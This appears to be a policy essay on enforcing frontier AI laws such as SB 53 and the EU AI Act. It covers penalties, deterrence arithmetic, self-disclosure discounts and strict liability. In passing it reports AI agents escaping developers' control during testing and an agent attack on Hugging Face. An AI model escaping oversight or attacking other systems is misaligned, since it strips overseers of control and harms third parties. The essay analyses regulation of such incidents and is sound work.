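Regulators have powers besides fines. The Commission can evaluate a model, order corrections, and restrict or recall the model. BIS, the US export control agency, can issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in goods subject to US export rules. For a company that needs a steady supply of chips, a denial order could be worse than any fine in the table. SB 53 gives the state far fewer options. Its main sanction is the civil penalty, which only the Attorney General can seek, according to PolicyRisk.

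### Formal actions up to December 2026

No regulator appears to have fined a developer under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Most known formal actions in 2026 are investigations and lawsuits under other laws.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | California Attorney General | xAI | Investigation into sexual images made with its Grok model |
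| June | US Commerce Department | Anthropic | Licence requirement for two models, withdrawn on June 30 |
| August | European Commission | More than 30 companies | First requests for information |
| By early October | California Attorney General | OpenAI | Investigation and subpoena over the attack on Hugging Face |
| October or November | European Commission | OpenAI, Anthropic | Further requests about escaped agents |
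| November 16 | California Attorney General | OpenAI | Lawsuit over the same attack and other incidents |
| By mid-November | At least eight US states | OpenAI | Lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users |

The California Department of Justice reported the Grok investigation in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The count of eight states comes from the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which reports that those suits allege that ChatGPT hurt children and gave dangerous medical advice. The suits have little to do with frontier safety rules.

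Only the two sets of European requests are clearly based on a frontier AI law. Bloomberg's unnamed sources date the second set to October, while ECO reported November. By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

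In California's lawsuit, the state wants injunctions, civil penalties and any profits that OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that it asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be about

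80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

But the court could instead count misleading statements, which may have reached millions of people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. California's unfair competition law also requires courts to consider whether a breach was wilful and how long it lasted. In a deception case, the older law could therefore lead to a much larger penalty than SB 53, and one that depends more on how blameworthy the company was.

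Four campaign groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They ask only for an injunction. Their suit is private, and only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

### Three kinds of rule-breaking company

Robert Kagan and John Scholz (1984), in *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies*, describe three images that officials have of companies that break rules:

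- An **amoral calculator** breaks a rule when it expects to profit. The official should act like a police officer and make the breach unprofitable.
- A **political citizen** generally obeys the law but resists a rule it thinks is unreasonable. The official should act like a politician, explaining the rule and sometimes changing it.
- An **organisationally incompetent** company means to comply but manages its staff badly. The official should act like a consultant and help it to improve.

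Arden looks like a calculator and Brook like an incompetent company. A developer that openly defends a narrow reading of its own safety framework may be a political citizen, or a calculator using legal arguments to its advantage. Kagan and Scholz warn that officials who treat every company as the same type will make predictable mistakes. Heavy fines can make a cooperative company hostile, and friendly advice gives a calculator more time to profit from its breach.

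One company can also fit all three types. Its lawyers may dispute a rule, its engineers may never have heard of it, and its sales director may hope to evade it. In its complaint, California blames OpenAI's "internal culture" for putting growth ahead of safety, which is close to the calculator image. But it also alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. A company that missed the signs needs better monitoring, while one that ignored them may need a stronger reason to act.

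### Starting gently and escalating

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite (1992) offer a way to proceed without knowing a company's type. In *Responsive Regulation*, they arrange sanctions in a pyramid, with the ones that officials should use most often at the bottom:

1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil penalty
4. A criminal penalty
5. Suspension of a licence
6. Permanent loss of the licence

Officials normally start with persuasion, move to tougher measures if the company refuses to comply, and ease off when it cooperates. The company's response also helps officials tell an honest mistake, which the company corrects after the first letter, from a calculated breach, where it waits to see whether anything worse follows. Persuasion works better when both sides know that the regulator can impose the most severe penalties.

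The Commission's approach has roughly followed this pattern. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, calls the Commission's supervision before August "very cooperative". The Commission then made formal requests, and one of its officials told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a safety group, wanted the Commission to use its powers early because she expected the first few months to shape enforcement for years.

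Evidence from other fields supports parts of both positions:

- **Inspections reduce harm.** Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with similar workplaces they had not. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected ones, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.
- **Fines can influence other companies.** Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine on a US pulp or paper mill was followed by a fall of about two-thirds in the state's rate of water pollution violations over the next year. Most of the effect came from other mills, which had seen that the regulator was serious.
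- **The effect of penalties can fade.** Gray and Mendeloff (2005) found that US workplace inspections that led to a penalty cut serious injuries by about 19% in 1979–85, but by a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98.
- **Fear of punishment may explain little.** Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) surveyed the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes and found little sign that those who expected detection and severe penalties complied more.

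Direct tests of escalation are less encouraging. Nielsen and Parker (2009) studied how Australian companies responded to the competition regulator and found only partial support for the theory. The Californian study is the strongest of these because it used randomly chosen inspections, but it tested whether inspections work, not whether officials should start gently.

Frontier AI fits the theory in one respect, because a few companies will deal with the same regulators for years and have reason to care about their reputations. It fits badly in another, because a regulator can warn a restaurant twice about its kitchen before closing it, but a company's first serious mistake with a dangerous model could be a disaster.

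The penalties at the top of the pyramid are also weak or hard to use. AI developers generally have no licence that a regulator could revoke, and SB 53 has few penalties harsher than its $1 million fine. The EU can restrict a model, but restricting an American company's model could provoke US retaliation. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A company that expects the Commission to give in to such pressure has less reason to answer its letters.

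### When a fine is large enough to deter

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the company has to pay, *F* is the fine and *G* is what it gains from the breach. Gary Becker made this the standard economic treatment of punishment in 1968.

Suppose a company has a turnover of €30 billion and a 25% chance of detection. A fine of 3% would be €900 million, so the expected cost is

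0.25 × €900 million = €225 million

A single fine at SB 53's maximum has an expected cost of

0.25 × $1 million = $250,000

A few weeks' lead over a rival could easily be worth more than $250,000 to a frontier developer, and might even be worth more than €225 million. The company earns €2.5 billion a month, so a breach that raised one month's revenue by 10% would bring in €250 million. The Commission would then need to detect about 28% of such breaches to remove the incentive, even if it always imposed the maximum fine.

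Counting violations separately helps a little. If Arden failed to publish a framework or a transparency report and missed four quarterly summaries, it could owe $6 million, with an expected cost of $1.5 million.

The same condition gives a practical reason to punish concealment more heavily. If hiding the evidence cuts the chance of detection from 25% to 10%, the fine has to rise to keep the expected cost the same:

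€225 million ÷ 0.10 = €2.25 billion

This penalty is 7.5% of turnover, two and a half times the EU maximum of 3% for model providers. If the penalty were a uniform 3%, a company that destroyed its records would have a lower expected cost than one that kept them.

The formula omits a great deal:

- **Proof.** Regulators have to prove a breach as well as detect it. If they succeed in 60% of the cases they detect, the expected cost falls from €225 million to €135 million.
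- **The likely fine.** Regulators rarely impose the maximum, especially for a first breach.
- **Other costs.** A company under investigation may lose customers, staff and management time, and these losses can exceed the fine.
- **Time.** A company gains now and pays years later, if at all.
- **Individuals.** A manager who earns a bonus for an early launch does not personally pay the company's fine.
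- **Harm to others.** A fine that just exceeds the company's gain may be far below the damage it risks, and no fine can recover billions from a bankrupt company.
- **Judgement.** Managers may misjudge their chance of being caught, and many obey the law without calculating anything.

The formula is still useful for showing that a maximum penalty is too low. In 2023 the US data storage company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping hard drives to Huawei without a licence. BIS said the penalty was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit from the sales. If a company considers only expected profit, a fine of just over twice the profit from a violation deters it only if the regulator catches nearly half of all such violations.

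Catching more breaches may work better than raising fines. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside reviewers check whether a developer is following its own framework. Reviewers may find breaches that the company has overlooked, and employees sometimes tell reviewers things they have not told senior managers. The evidence comes from other industries. The reviews also create risks, because a reviewer can leak secrets and staff may be less frank if they know that outsiders will read their messages.

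### A response for each category

None of the AI laws prescribes the responses in this table, but a regulator could apply many of them under existing powers.

| Category | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported activity, honest | A short deadline to file, then a small penalty for each day late | Investigation of what the company knew |
| Open breach | An order to fix the fault, with a fine that depends on the danger and the carelessness | Delay of new releases until the company complies |
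| Deliberate evasion | A heavy fine, repayment of profits and an outside monitor | Prosecution, or exclusion from the market |
| Lawful avoidance | Designation of the model, or a clearer rule | A purpose test for artificial arrangements |
| Activity outside any regime | No penalty; requests for information | New law, conditions for market entry or diplomacy |

**Honest non-reporting** needs a quick correction because the missing report is what the regulator needs most. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. A large fine for every late form could lead companies to send reports that their lawyers have stripped of anything useful. A daily penalty keeps pressure on the company to file after the deadline. If Brook had two weeks' grace and then paid $5,000 a day, it would owe nothing for filing ten days late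 and $430,000 for filing a hundred days late.

The EU has daily penalties for some AI products, but Article 101 does not clearly provide them for breaches of the rules on models. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power this summer to impose 5% daily penalties over products such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. If this means 5% of average daily turnover, as in the EU's Digital Services Act, a company with €30 billion in annual turnover would owe about €4 million a day. Draft rules for those products would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a company would find it harder to delay until the case expires.

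A regulator should seek to correct an **open breach** before imposing a fine. Homewood and colleagues suggest, in the context of voluntary reviews, that a company could delay certain actions until it complies in key areas. A regulator could ask for the same thing. A month's delay may be more persuasive than a $1 million fine to a developer racing its competitors. If the company has a reasonable but mistaken reading of the law, a modest fine and a published decision would settle the question for other companies.

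**Deliberate evasion** justifies prosecution, but only where a criminal law applies. SB 53's penalties are civil and the AI Act's fines on providers are administrative, so prosecutors would need a separate offence such as fraud, obstruction of an investigation or chip smuggling. Prosecuting the people who gave the orders also holds managers to account when the company's fine doesn't affect their bonuses.

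Excluding a company from the market should be a last resort, because it also harms customers who may have done nothing wrong, such as a hospital that relies on the company's model. A regulator can limit the damage by blocking new releases first and giving existing customers time to switch.

Nobody should fine Calder, because no regime covers its model. Other countries can still negotiate over the model or set conditions for selling it.

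### Discounts for companies that confess

BIS starts from a lower penalty if a company reports its own violation. For a shipment worth $10 million, its guidelines, as revised in 2024, give these starting points:

| | No self-disclosure | Self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $10 million | Up to $5 million |
| Egregious | Up to $20 million | Up to $10 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for factors such as cooperation and past violations. It can also treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. As under the UK tax scale, a company that discloses serious misconduct can face a penalty in the same range as one that hid a lesser breach.

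A discount has to be large to tempt a company that expects to escape. If it confesses, it pays the fine *F* less a discount *d*. If it stays silent, its expected cost is *p* × *F*. It therefore gains from confessing only if

1 − *d* < *p*

If a company has a 25% chance of being caught, the discount for reporting itself must be more than 75% to make reporting less expensive than staying silent. With a 50% discount on a €900 million fine, the company would pay €450 million for certain if it reported the breach, compared with an expected €225 million if it said nothing. A 50% discount is therefore more likely to attract honest companies, or those that expect an employee to disclose the breach.

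Companies could abuse large discounts for confessing. A company could break a rule on purpose, keep the profit and confess if an investigation seems likely. It could reveal one missing report to distract officials from a falsified log. It could also confess to trivial breaches regularly to look responsible. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations companies reported under a US environmental disclosure scheme were typically minor. Toffel and Short (2011), however, found that companies that disclosed violations tended to improve their compliance afterwards.

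The same scheme, run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, has sensible safeguards. A company must normally report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and before the agency finds it independently. It must also fix the problem, and it cannot use the scheme for a repeat of the same violation at the same site within three years. If the company meets every condition, the agency waives the punitive part of the penalty but can still recover what the company gained from the violation, which makes it much less attractive to break a rule while planning to confess later.

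An AI regulator could copy these conditions and also require the company to preserve all logs and messages about the breach, because officials can't otherwise tell whether it has disclosed everything. A company that had would pay far less, while one that held something back would lose the whole discount.

### Whether proving intent is worth the delay

The first objection to grading penalties by intent is that it slows regulators down. US prosecutors announced charges against Huawei in January 2019 and won a conviction in November 2026. A frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time. Under strict liability, the regulator only needs to prove that the breach happened, so it could punish Arden for its missing documents without finding out who edited the logs.

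Strict liability also encourages a company to take precautions that an official would not know to demand. The company knows its own systems best, and it pays for any breach it fails to prevent.

But strict liability can discourage a company from looking for problems. Jennifer Arlen (1994) showed that a company may monitor its employees less if everything it finds increases its chance of punishment. An AI developer that owed a fine for every escaped agent would have a reason not to look for them. This danger is greatest for incidents, where the regulator depends on the developer's own monitoring. The danger is much smaller for a document with a fixed deadline, because monitoring less wouldn't help the company avoid a fine.

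The two approaches can work together. A regulator could impose a modest penalty for a missing filing without proving fault, as SB 53 already allows, while still investigating intent. Arden would have to file within weeks, and the state could seek a much larger penalty later if it proved that someone had falsified the logs. An honest company would pay little under this approach, but a dishonest one could not escape the first penalty by arguing about its state of mind. SB 53's maximum leaves almost no room for a larger second penalty, so California would have to raise it for deliberate breaches or rely on other laws.

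Developers should be strictly liable for failing to report an incident they know about, and those that report promptly should be treated more leniently. A developer that reports ten escapes may have better monitoring than one that reports none.

### Dangerous mistakes and harmless lies

An honest error can also be more dangerous than a concealed breach. Farrow's faulty update left its model weights exposed for six weeks, although nobody at the company meant to break a rule. Garnet's manager hid extra training that took a model 3% over California's threshold. Garnet behaved worse, but the extra training may have added very little danger. An agency that ranked cases only by blame would send its best investigators to Garnet while Farrow's weights were still exposed.

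This objection is right about emergencies. A regulator that learns of exposed weights or an escaped agent should first stop the danger by ordering the company to close the access or pause the test, whatever the company's motives. It can set the fine once investigators know what happened. Aviation regulators similarly ground an aircraft type before anyone has established who was at fault.

The fine should also depend on the danger involved. If Farrow had ignored a warning about the update, its carelessness would deserve a larger penalty than Brook's missing form because far more was at stake. But an official who judged only by danger would let Arden off if its model turned out to be safe. Arden's lie would still have prevented the state from checking, and the next company to lie might have a more dangerous model.

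Current laws only partly equip regulators to handle an emergency. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a serious risk without first proving intent, but the Commission normally has to evaluate the model beforehand, which could take longer than an agent needs to attack another company. In California, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction under the state's general laws, but the request for one against OpenAI came four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Lawmakers could let an official order a developer to disconnect a model from the internet for a few days, and require a judge to review the order before it could be extended.
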